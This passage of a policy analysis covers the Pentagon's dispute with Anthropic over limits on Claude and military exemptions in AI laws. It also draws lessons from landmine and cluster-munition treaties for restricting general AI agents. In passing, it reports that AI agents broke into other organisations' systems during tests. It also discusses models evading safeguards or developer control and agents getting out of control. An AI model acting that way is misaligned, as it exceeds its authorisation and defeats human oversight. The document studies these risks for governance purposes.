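Anthropic argued that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. Agencies can lawfully obtain a lot of scattered information about Americans. A shortage of analysts used to limit what they could do with it, but a model that can read all of it removes that limit. Amodei also warned that Claude might collect more about people than its user intended.

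Anthropic could also argue that its limits had done no visible harm. They had been in force for two years, and in that time the Pentagon had given the company a contract worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a top-secret clearance. Michael's memo also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

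The reliability argument will no longer hold once the models improve enough, and Amodei himself spoke of what "today's technology" can do. The argument also supports a testing requirement better than it supports a supplier's veto, since the Pentagon could in principle show that a particular system works well enough. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic is right about Claude's reliability.

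The two exclusions also did little to restrict general agents. Anthropic's military policy allowed offensive cyber operations, probably the most likely military use of such agents. Language models are too slow to steer a small drone, so a ban on using them in autonomous weapons would matter mainly for systems that direct many weapons from a headquarters. Under the terms that Hegseth rejected, the military could have used Claude to plan a campaign and break into foreign networks.

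### The agreements with eight other companies

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" (Vincent 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The phrase lists no prohibited uses. Individual contracts may, but their full texts do not appear to be public.

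OpenAI has said the most about its terms, in a post on its February agreement. It claimed three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions. The first two closely match Anthropic's exclusions, so it is puzzling that the Pentagon accepted them from OpenAI but punished Anthropic.

The contract language that OpenAI released largely resolves the puzzle. It lets the Pentagon use the system for all lawful purposes, except that the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Where none of these requires human control, the clause doesn't prohibit that use. Anthropic wanted a limit that applied whatever the policy was, while OpenAI's clause mostly restates limits the Pentagon has set for itself.

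OpenAI argued that the contract offers more than this. The contract cites the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, and OpenAI said those standards would continue to bind the Pentagon even if the policy changed. That would be a real protection if a court agreed, though the directive already permits autonomous weapons. OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety software and staff involved. A cloud model is hard to use in a drone that has lost its connection, but it could still choose targets for weapons that are connected. After criticism, the company added a promise that the government would not intentionally use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. That promise presumably would not cover accidental collection.

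In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei dismissed the safety software as "safety theater." He was writing about a rival on the day it took over his company's business, so his judgment should carry somewhat less weight. On autonomous weapons, however, the published clause supports his view more than OpenAI's description of a red line.

Google's position is even weaker on paper. Its 2018 principles would have given it a written reason to refuse weapons work, but a company can drop a voluntary rule without negotiating with anyone, and Google dropped this one more than a year before it signed the classified agreement in May.

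### The Senate bill on commercial models

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. It would cover companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more, subject to some other conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the rules.

Companies would have to tell the Pentagon who can access their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how they protect them. They would also have to report evasions of safeguards, "unprompted autonomous actions" and other worrying behaviour by their models. They would have 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of weights. They would have to report a serious flaw or worrying behaviour within seven days of realising the problem was material. At least every 90 days,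 they would have to certify that their information was still accurate.

Of the bill's sponsors, Banks talks about spies and insiders, while Gillibrand talks about the Pentagon deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails". As Vincent describes it, the bill addresses Banks's concern more fully. It gives the Pentagon information about its suppliers but does not restrict how the Pentagon uses their models, so it would not have settled the dispute with Anthropic.

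The reports could still help with the argument about reliability, because a record of models acting without instructions would be better evidence than a company's assurances or an official's suspicions. But the D.C. Circuit counted Claude's past refusals against Anthropic, so a supplier might hesitate to report a fault that could later support its exclusion. Legal protection for honest reports would reduce that hesitation.

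### How much one company's refusal can achieve

Anthropic's refusal delayed the Pentagon somewhat. By June the Pentagon had completed about two thirds of its move from Anthropic to competing suppliers, and Michael said that OpenAI and Google models were going onto classified networks with minimal disruption, according to MeriTalk. In the meantime the military kept using Claude, including in the war with Iran. A supplier has leverage for about as long as its customer needs to replace it, which in this case seems to have been months.

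One company's refusal is a weak limit on the Pentagon when other suppliers are available. If four suppliers each had an independent one-half chance of refusing a certain use, all four would refuse only one time in sixteen. In practice, companies' decisions affect one another. When one refuses, the contract becomes more valuable to the others, and if the government punishes that company, the rest have a reason to avoid the same treatment. Employees can push their companies to refuse, as they did at Google in 2018. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March, but both companies signed the May agreements.

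In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software. The National Security Agency was reportedly using it within weeks, although the Pentagon still considered the company a supply chain risk. In May Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". The government might therefore tolerate a supplier's conditions when it can't get the same capability elsewhere. It could also use the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had already threatened to do. Whether a company could refuse would then depend on how the courts read that law.

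Anthropic feared that its refusal would cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, and more than a hundred worried business customers contacted it. But when it went public in November, investors valued it at almost $2 trillion. A smaller company that depended on military contracts would have found it much harder to refuse.

Lin's judgment, if it stands, stops the government from punishing a supplier for its public views and from ordering all military contractors to shun it. It also overturned the decisions of eight other agencies to stop using Claude. It does not require the Pentagon to buy from Anthropic or to accept any supplier's limits. Hegseth can keep the "any lawful use" term in every contract and deal only with companies that accept it. The D.C. Circuit's ruling also lets him keep Claude out of covered contracts that other companies hold.

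Anthropic won the right to refuse, at least in one court, but a company's refusal could not constrain the Pentagon for long unless its competitors refused too. An agreement among them to refuse might violate competition law. A general limit on what the military does with AI would have to come from Congress, the Pentagon's own policy or a treaty.

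## Military and national security exemptions in AI laws and treaties

The EU's AI Act of 2024, the broadest AI law now in force, exempts European armed forces. Most other AI rules also exclude military use, either explicitly or by covering only companies or services for the public. The wording of these exclusions matters for general agents because governments that agreed to restrict such agents would probably start from an exemption they already know.

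### What the EU AI Act excludes

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and puts heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as deciding who gets a loan. Paragraph 3 of *Article 2*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, leaves member states' powers over national security untouched and excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that are not on the EU market if their output is used in the EU only for those purposes. The Act would therefore not apply if a European army used an agent running on American servers for military purposes alone.

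The EU AI Act's military and national security exclusion depends on what a system is for, not on who runs it, according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). A private firm that identifies people from camera footage for an intelligence agency is exempt, but the EU's police and border agencies, Europol and Frontex, are not. An army is also not exempt in everything it does. If it used AI to mark exams at a school for soldiers' children, the purpose would arguably be education, which the Act covers.

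In practice the company that makes a system is the first to decide whether it is exempt, because the exemption under the Act depends on the purpose the maker states in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Governments define their own security interests, but in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice held that they cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The court defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism, and has ruled that road safety and the running of the courts fall outside it. The guidelines are not binding, so the court would make the final decision on a disputed system.

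### When a system changes hands

Under Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles, a military system comes under the Act when it is used for civilian purposes, even temporarily. If an army lends its image-recognition software to a rescue service for a week to look for flood victims, the rescue service must first check that the software complies.

A company that offers one system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act from the start. The guidelines give the example of a firm selling the same remote identification system to police forces and security agencies. Military customers of such companies may benefit indirectly, because the product has passed the civilian checks.

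The Act's civilian duties apply to a system once it leaves the army, but not to a civilian product that the army uses. The last sentence of the recital, reproduced in DATUREX's *Recital 24*, places a civilian system outside the Act once someone uses it for military purposes, with or without modification. The army can therefore buy any product on the civilian market and alter it as it likes without taking on any duties under the Act.

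The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*. The regulation's opening recitals concern late technical standards, burdens on smaller companies and a ban on AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, and they do not mention armed forces.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign. Parties agree to keep AI activities consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention treats national security and national defence differently (Council of Europe, 2024).

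A party to the Council of Europe's AI convention "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities that protect its national security interests, as quoted by SecurityWeek. A government may still apply the convention to these activities. If it doesn't, they must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the country's own democratic institutions. The convention excludes defence entirely. In its proposal that the EU join, the European Commission (2025) attributed this to the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. The negotiators could hardly have covered armies without exceeding their mandate, but they could have chosen to cover intelligence services.

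The convention's security clause is looser than the one in the EU AI Act. It covers activities "related to" national security interests, whereas the AI Act exempts systems only if security is their exclusive purpose, and it has no rule for dual-use systems. Each party also judges for itself what its interests are. SecurityWeek commented that in tense times a government can describe almost anything as relevant to national security. A conference of the parties reviews how the convention is working, but this is a much weaker check than a court that can overrule a government.

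The convention has no equivalent of Recital 24's text on civilian use of a military system. Its ordinary obligations would presumably apply once the activity no longer concerned defence or national security, but no clause requires the new user to check the system first.

### American state laws and Chinese rules

American states have passed a series of laws on companies that build frontier models, the most capable general models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists requirements for transparency plans, reports of critical incidents and, in Illinois, safety audits. California's 2025 law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, including the risk that a model evades its developer's control. The law's definition of catastrophic risk expressly excludes "lawful activity of the federal government". Under this partial exclusion,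 a developer need not plan for deaths caused by a lawful American strike, but it would still have to plan for a model that escapes while the developer is preparing it for the Pentagon.

China reaches a similar result by limiting which services its rules cover. Its 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The People's Liberation Army therefore needs no exemption for AI it uses internally. The measures also exclude a bank that uses a model only for its own staff, which makes the Chinese exclusion wider than the European one. China's 2021 Data Security Law explicitly leaves rules on military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

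### The White House accord and the Paris Declaration

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check that the controls work, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the rest. The accord is voluntary, and The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it carries no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could still punish a company for breaking a public promise, but criticizes the accord for leaving the government's own role undefined.

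None of the four layers mentions military use. The promise to monitor models during training and deployment has no exception for military customers, so the accord does not exclude them. But it binds only the companies. They promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*. That wording does not rule out a break-in ordered by Army Cyber Command, because the break-in would be intended.

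The White House does include explicit exemptions when it regulates the government itself. On the same day, Trump ordered agencies to offer their public services through one website, America.gov, and Crowell & Moring note that the order excludes the Department of War and the intelligence agencies. Among military suppliers, the leaders of Palantir, the main contractor for the Maven targeting system, and Microsoft's chief executive attended the accord meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo against Anthropic, is one of four leaders of a new task force that is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027.

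Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), an international text from November, also does not mention armies. Nine governments, including France, Britain and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, but the United States and China did not. The signatories name growing autonomy and loss of control among the risks they want to manage, and developers commit to mechanisms that can shut down model operations "within their control". A company probably no longer controls a model's operations once it has delivered the model to a classified military network. The White House memorandum of June 2026 in any case forbids suppliers to disable AI systems on which American forces depend.

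### Reasons for the exemptions

Governments give three main reasons for these exemptions. The first is that the body making the rules lacks legal authority over military or national security matters. The EU has only the powers that its members have given it, and Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each state. California faces a similar limit, because an American state cannot regulate how the federal government runs its armed forces. This reason explains the exemptions in the EU, Council of Europe and California texts, but it would not explain one in a federal law, because Congress has power over the armed forces. Congress is now considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and independent evaluation from AI companies. It could extend such duties to military systems.

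The second reason is secrecy. Recital 24 refers to the "specific nature and operational needs" of national security work. The Act makes companies document how high-risk systems work, show the documents to regulators and report serious incidents. An army would not want to do this for software that recognises tanks, because the documents could show which tanks it recognises and from how far away. This concern is real, but it is a stronger reason for confidential review than for no review. Pentagon officials with security clearances already review secret autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09.

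The third reason is that other law already applies. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* describes public international law as the "more appropriate" framework for military AI. In wartime, that chiefly means the law of war. States at the UN still disagree about whether that law is enough for autonomous weapons. For general agents it has a more basic gap, because it governs whom soldiers may attack and by what means but provides little guidance on how a laboratory should test an agent in peacetime or who must be able to switch it off.

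### What critics object to

Some critics say the scope of the EU exclusion is unclear. In March 2022 the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a legal advocacy group, examined an early draft and could not tell whether the Act would cover a company that developed military AI on its own initiative, without a government contract (ECNL, 2022). It was also unsure whether the Act would cover peacekeeping and conflict prevention, which may not involve lethal force. The final text resolves the first question by applying the exclusion to any type of entity, so such a company is exempt. The second question remains open because the Act does not define "military" or "defence".

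The boundary between policing and national security is harder to draw. The Act covers police work against threats to public security but not work for national security, which the court defines to include preventing terrorism. A counter-terrorism unit could therefore plausibly claim to be doing either. Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act* reports that human rights groups fear police forces will use the exemption to get around the Act's bans.

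Others argue that the legislators exempted more than they had to. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an article on Verfassungsblog, argues that the exclusion, which negotiators settled in the last stage of talks, contravenes earlier EU case law. In the 2020 judgment, the court held that EU law applied to a British power to make telecoms companies hand over data in bulk to intelligence agencies, because private companies were handling the data. The AI Act, by contrast, exempts private companies that do security work. "Contravenes" may be too strong, since legislators can give a new law a narrower scope than an old one. But the judgment weakens the claim that the EU had no power to go further.

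Critics of the Council of Europe's AI convention base their case on human rights. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), the position of the non-governmental organisations accredited to the Council, stresses that every member state must ratify the European Convention on Human Rights. That treaty has no blanket exemption for national security. A state may restrict privacy on security grounds, for instance, but only by law and as far as necessary, and the European Court of Human Rights can review the restriction. ECNL's Francesca Fanucci, quoted in SecurityWeek, called the AI convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she seriously questioned whether anyone could enforce them effectively.

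Governments reply that systems exempt from one law are still subject to others. Security services remain bound by human rights treaties, the AI convention repeats that duty, and the EU exclusion ends as soon as a system has another purpose. This is a reasonable answer to worries about surveillance, where courts have decades of experience, but it poorly addresses worries about losing control of an agent, because no human rights treaty requires anyone to test for that.

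### One model, a bank and an army

A hypothetical law bans selling, putting into service or using general agents in the EU, but allows AI services. Its drafters copy the AI Act's exclusions for military systems and for research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. A company trains one large model, which it can use to build a service that answers a bank's questions. It can also turn the model into a general agent by adding software that lets the model choose and carry out its own steps. A bank wants the agent to run its back office, and an army wants it to manage its supplies.

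| Stage | Agent for the bank | Agent for the army |
|---|---|---|
| Training and laboratory tests | Lawful | Lawful |
| Trials outside the laboratory | Forbidden | Lawful |
| Sale | Forbidden | Lawful if this version has only military purposes |
| Daily use | Forbidden | Lawful, also for a contractor |
| Use for flood relief or policing | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The company may train the model and build the agent without any military customer, because the research exclusion covers everyone until the product reaches the market. Using the finished agent in its own offices would count as putting it into service, which the law forbids. But if the company uses the agent to help design the next one, it could claim that this is still development. The AI Act does not clearly settle this case, which may be the most important one because many safety researchers worry about agents that speed up AI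 research.

If the company advertises one agent to both the army and the bank, the agent is a dual-use product and the company breaks the law. If it gives the army's agent a separate name and manual, and sells the bank only the question-answering service, both sales are lawful even though both products contain the same model. The army could also buy the bank's service and add the missing software itself, since a civilian system that it modifies for military purposes is exempt. The company could forbid this by contract, as Anthropic tried to do with two uses of Claude, but the law would not require it to.

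The EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models would narrow the gap left by its military exclusion. As INNOQ's *Article 2* shows, the Act regulates these models as well as the systems that people build from them, and developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks. The military exclusion mentions only "AI systems", whereas the nearby research exclusions mention "AI systems or AI models". A company that sold the same model to an army and a bank would therefore still have these duties. On a literal reading, it would have them even if it made the model for the army alone. A government would argue that national security is outside the EU's powers altogether, and might well win.

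The hypothetical law works as intended for a bank customer. It does much less about an agent that gets out of control, because such an agent is dangerous whatever its owner's purpose. It can also be dangerous before it is sold. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and the research exclusion would exempt that stage from the law.

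The exemption would also help the company pay for the agent, since sales to the army would make it worth developing even if banks couldn't buy it. Foreign inspectors who found a general agent in the company's laboratory could not treat it as a violation, because building it is lawful and only its later use could break the rules.

Drafters could close most of these gaps by applying the restriction to the training of a model, or to any agent above a certain capability, whoever the customer is. They could also have a confidential reviewer assess military agents instead of a public regulator. Either change would apply an AI law to the armed forces' own programmes, which the governments that wrote Article 2(3) and the Council of Europe's defence clause have so far declined to allow.

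## The landmine and cluster-munition bans and the powers that stayed out

The treaties banning antipersonnel landmines (1997) and cluster munitions (2008) have no exemption for armed forces. They apply in war as well as in peace, and governments cannot attach exceptions when they join. Most governments have joined the landmine treaty, and more than half have joined the cluster-munition treaty. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither.

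### Two treaties made without consensus

Governments first tried to deal with landmines in the CCW, where every member has an effective veto. In 1996 they tightened its rules, for instance by requiring that antipersonnel mines be detectable with metal detectors, but could not agree on a ban. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa just over a year later to sign one. Only governments that declared support for a ban could participate fully. At the final negotiations, in Oslo in September 1997, these governments could settle disputes by a two-thirds vote. The American delegation asked for an exception for Korea and a long delay before the main duties applied. The others refused, and the United States did not sign.

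On 3 December 1997, 122 countries signed the Ottawa convention, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). Six charities and advocacy groups had founded the campaign five years earlier, and it shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize.

Norway used the same method for cluster munitions after CCW members failed to agree on negotiations in 2006. Governments adopted a text in Dublin in May 2008 and began signing it in Oslo that December. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980, but supporters of the Oslo convention helped block it because they thought it would legitimize newer ones. A consensus rule can therefore stop a weak limit as well as a strong one. Egypt and Iran still object that governments negotiated the landmine treaty outside the UN, but some campaigners want to negotiate a treaty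 on autonomous weapons the same way.

### What the treaties ban

The Ottawa convention bars its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring mines that explode when a person touches them or comes near. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten years to clear their land, though many have obtained extensions to the clearance deadline. Antivehicle mines remain legal, and so do mines that a soldier sets off by command. A member could therefore use Russia's MON-50, which fires about 500 steel fragments in one direction, if a soldier triggers it, but not with a tripwire.

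Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that release many small explosives over a wide area. Some of these fail to explode and then act much like mines. The Oslo convention bans cluster munitions but exempts weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, if each one weighs more than four kilograms, can find and attack a single target, and can electronically destroy and deactivate itself. The convention therefore allows a shell that releases two such sensor-guided charges over a tank column. Narrow autonomy counted in a weapon's favour because the negotiators were mainly concerned about indiscriminate harm.

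The landmine treaty makes no such exception for mines with sensors. Designers of Russia's POM-3 mine claimed in 2015 that it could distinguish soldiers from civilians by the vibration of their footsteps. Treaty members may not use the mine even if the claim is true, because a person's approach still sets it off.

### Reasons for staying out

The United States stayed out of the landmine ban mainly because of Korea. Mines near the inter-Korean border are meant to slow a northern attack on Seoul, which is about 50 kilometres away. China and Russia have cited their long land borders. In 2024 Cuba, Egypt, India, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea told the UN that they supported the treaty's humanitarian aims but had particular security needs. Singapore defended a state's right to acquire arms for self-defence.

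Few of these governments defend the weapon itself. The UN General Assembly votes every year on a resolution supporting the landmine treaty, and no state voted against it from 1997 to 2022. In 2024, 173 states voted in favour, Russia voted against and 14 abstained, including the United States and India. China neither opposed the resolution nor abstained. Singapore voted in favour although it had not joined the treaty.

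Finland joined the landmine ban in 2012 despite sharing a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia, so a long border does not by itself explain who stayed out. But Finland was then at peace with Russia, did not expect to fight it soon, and had artillery as a good alternative to mines. The case for keeping mines is stronger on the Korean border, because the attacker's route is short and the two sides never signed a peace treaty.

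### Stockpiles, production and casualties

By 2025, 94 treaty members had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. More than 50 countries had once made antipersonnel mines, and as many as 40 had stopped, including four non-members: the United States, Egypt, Israel and Nepal. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines still listed 12 producers, all outside the treaty, but found signs of current production or development in only four of them. One of those four was India, whose army began receiving an order of 700,000 new mines in 2021.

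The treaty changed less than these figures suggest, because governments that cared least about mines found it easiest to join. Some members did give up large arsenals, however, including Finland, which destroyed about a million mines.

Casualties are a poorer measure. Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and leftover explosives fell from roughly 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose again. The yearly totals were 7,073 in 2020, 5,544 in 2021, 4,710 in 2022, 5,757 in 2023 and 6,279 in 2024. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports 6,929 for 2025, the highest total since 2020. Myanmar and Syria, both non-members, accounted for half of the 2025 total, according to figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Many victims in Syria were returning to land where the fighting had already ended.

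In 2024, factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540 of the casualties and improvised mines, which are mostly the work of armed groups, caused 2,077. A treaty among governments can do little about improvised mines, and clearing old mines takes decades. The totals are therefore not enough to conclude that the ban failed or to estimate how many people it saved.

Cluster munitions caused at least 1,063 casualties in 2025, nearly 240 percent more than the year before, according to MAG's *New reports deadly legacy of cluster munitions* (2026). Of these, 927 were in Ukraine, according to DanChurchAid's *New report* (2026). Members of the convention banning the weapons have kept their promise, but the ban has not stopped the armies that use them. Nukta reported that none of the countries known to have used cluster munitions in 2025 was among the convention's 112 members.

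### American policy and the stigma argument

Supporters of the bans argue that they restrained even the powers that stayed out. The political scientist Adam Bower made this case in a 2017 book, *Norms Without the Great Powers*. In their view, a widely supported ban makes a weapon shameful, so leaders have to explain using it. A ban also has practical effects. An American commander in a coalition cannot ask British engineers to lay mines, and manufacturers lose customers. In 2015 Singapore's only known producer, the government-linked company ST Engineering, said it no longer designed, made or sold antipersonnel mines.

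American policy gives the argument some support, although it has changed with almost every president.

| President | Policy on antipersonnel mines |
|---|---|
| George H. W. Bush | Stopped exports in 1992 |
| Clinton | Declined to sign in 1997, then aimed to join by 2006 if alternatives were ready |
| George W. Bush | Dropped the aim of joining in 2004, but decided to give up mines that don't deactivate themselves |
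| Obama | Ended production and barred use outside Korea in 2014 |
| Trump, first term | Lifted the geographic limit in 2020 |
| Biden | Restored it in 2022, then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024 |
| Trump, second term | Reversed limits on use in 2025 |

The only known U.S. use of antipersonnel mines between the end of the 1991 Gulf War and Biden's transfers was a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. But American forces in those years mostly advanced under air cover, and minefields would have got in their way. Either stigma or low military value could explain this restraint, so the record doesn't show how much each mattered. A better test of stigma is a war in which an army badly wants the weapon.

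Russia has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine, some made as recently as 2021. Ukraine belongs to the landmine treaty, but the evidence that its forces also use these mines has grown since 2022. Volunteers raised money for 10,000 3D-printed mines that drones could drop, and one seller offered metal mines at about $2.50 each. The deputy director of a Ukrainian demining centre told Le Monde that "[m]oral considerations have no place when defending oneself".

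On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would send Ukraine antipersonnel mines, and on 2 December it announced a second transfer. The transfers contradicted its own 2022 policy, which had restored limits on the mines, and apparently a 32-year-old export ban. Lloyd Austin, then defence secretary, explained that Russian soldiers were now leading attacks on foot, which these mines are designed to stop.

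Cluster munitions followed a similar course. In 2008 the Pentagon promised that after 2018 it would no longer use those that left more than 1 percent of their explosives unexploded, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. Between July 2023 and October 2024 the United States announced at least seven transfers of cluster munitions to Ukraine, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban* (2025). None of the main parties to these transfers had joined the Oslo convention. Mines Action Canada reported that Israel resumed production under a three-year contract with the Pentagon, after saying in 2020 that its last known manufacturer had stopped. North Korea has supplied cluster munitions to Russia. In August 2026 the State Department told Congress about a planned delivery of almost 50,000 American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's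 *Streubomben Monitor 2026 Major Findings* (2026).

Stigma did affect how governments behaved. The United States stressed that the mines it sent to Ukraine would become inert after a set time and that Ukraine had promised not to use them in populated areas. Ukraine's treaty report of April 2025 states in capital letters that the country does not produce antipersonnel mines. A government that felt no shame about the weapon would have little reason to deny making it. The bans seem to have made these weapons politically harder to use, but governments used them anyway once they expected enough military benefit.

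### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Lithuania left the cluster-munition convention on 6 March 2025, according to the Cluster Munition Coalition's *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025), and was the first state to do so. Twelve days later the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving the landmine treaty. They cited the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus and wanted "flexibility and freedom of choice" for their forces. Finland announced on 1 April that it also planned to leave the landmine treaty.

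The three Baltic states deposited their withdrawals from the Mine Ban Treaty with the UN on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland deposited its withdrawal on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026. Poland followed on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* calls these the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

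The armies concerned had shown little enthusiasm for mines. Latvia's armed forces advised against withdrawal in January 2024, and their commander said other weapons were far more efficient. Finland's forces said in 2022 that they did not see antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. In December 2024 Estonia's commander told a parliamentary committee that the country had no current need to leave, but three months later his minister recommended leaving. Finland's prime minister said there was no immediate military threat. The governments left anyway because they wanted the option of using mines if a war went badly.

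The treaty's withdrawal terms may also have hurried the states that left. A withdrawal takes effect after six months, but if the state is then at war, it remains bound until the war ends. The clause is supposed to stop members from leaving when the ban matters most, but it also gives a government that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace.

Ukraine had missed that chance. On 18 July 2025 it notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty until its war with Russia ended, and the UN depositary circulated the notice on 21 July. Ukraine cited a rule in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties that lets a state leave or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. It argued that it had joined while relying on the 1994 Budapest Memorandum, in which Russia, Britain and the United States promised not to use force against it.

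The International Campaign to Ban Landmines replies that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention excludes this rule during armed conflict. That goes too far, because the article only leaves open the questions that a war raises for treaties. The campaign argues much more convincingly that the landmine treaty's drafters foresaw Ukraine's situation and decided that the ban should continue, since the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and expressly delays withdrawal during a war. Several governments have lodged objections, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025). Ukraine continued to use and produce mines.

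The UN secretary-general, at least 22 treaty members and 101 Nobel laureates criticized the five departing states. Security apparently mattered more to those states than the criticism, and nobody imposed a serious penalty on them. But by November 2026 no other state had followed them out of the landmine treaty. The treaty had 166 members before the five withdrew and 162 after they left and Lebanon joined.

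The number of mines may change more than the number of treaty members. According to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026), Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter as many as all members had destroyed, and officials have suggested exporting some to allies. Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028, about as many as it once destroyed.

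American forces may have used mines too. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that open-source researchers found signs that American aircraft dropped antivehicle mines near populated areas of Iran in March 2026. The Ottawa convention does not bar even its members from using antivehicle mines, but the system apparently used can also carry antipersonnel mines, which the convention bans.

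### Why the powers accepted a ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 the CCW's members agreed to Protocol IV, which bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The United States, Russia, China and India all joined. The protocol does not forbid research or production, and it permits lasers that measure distance, guide bombs or disable an enemy's sensors, even if they sometimes blind someone by accident.

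The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, an appeal by the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, treats the protocol on blinding lasers as proof that early prevention works. Timing did help. The lasers were close to deployment: a Chinese company was already advertising one, and the US Army was developing another that could be mounted on a rifle, which the Pentagon cancelled that autumn. But no army had large stocks of them or depended on them in its war plans, whereas mines had been in arsenals for generations by the time governments tried to ban them.

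The low military value of blinding lasers probably mattered at least as much as the timing of the ban. An army that can aim a laser at a soldier's eyes can usually shoot him, and its own pilots are vulnerable to the same weapon. The major powers gave up little because the protocol still allowed the useful lasers. Armies might have used few blinding lasers even without the ban, so it is hard to know how much it prevented.

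General agents would be harder to ban than blinding lasers, because armed forces expect broad benefits from AI and companies already sell the models on which such agents could run. An early ban would still be easier than a late one, but the useful functions of agents are much harder to separate from the dangerous ones than a laser rangefinder is from a laser built to blind people.

### What carries over to AI agents

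As in the Ottawa process, willing governments could agree to restrict general agents without giving the United States, Russia or China a veto, and the rule might influence companies and allies elsewhere. But a ban that some powers refuse to join is much more useful for mines than it would be for agents. Treaty members released about 1,115 square kilometres of suspected minefields for use in 2024, and a cleared field in Cambodia is safe to farm whether or not Russia has joined. A country that gave up general agents, however, would still be exposed to attacks on its networks by agents from abroad.

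Checking compliance with limits on AI agents would also be harder. The landmine treaty has no permanent inspectorate, and most public monitoring comes from campaigners who collect photographs, interviews and official reports. This works because mines leave evidence. Human Rights Watch investigators connected Ukrainian forces to mine-laying rockets around Izium with the help of factory markings from 1986 and handwriting on a warhead. An AI agent in a military headquarters leaves no such physical evidence. Even an inspector who found the software might not be able to tell whether people were approving its steps.

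A state could also return to a banned AI agent faster than to mines. Poland and Finland have to build up production again, so their neighbours can watch and prepare. A state that had stopped running a general agent but kept a copy could restart it within days, long before a six-month notice period ended. Destroying stocks is therefore a much less lasting commitment for software than for mines.

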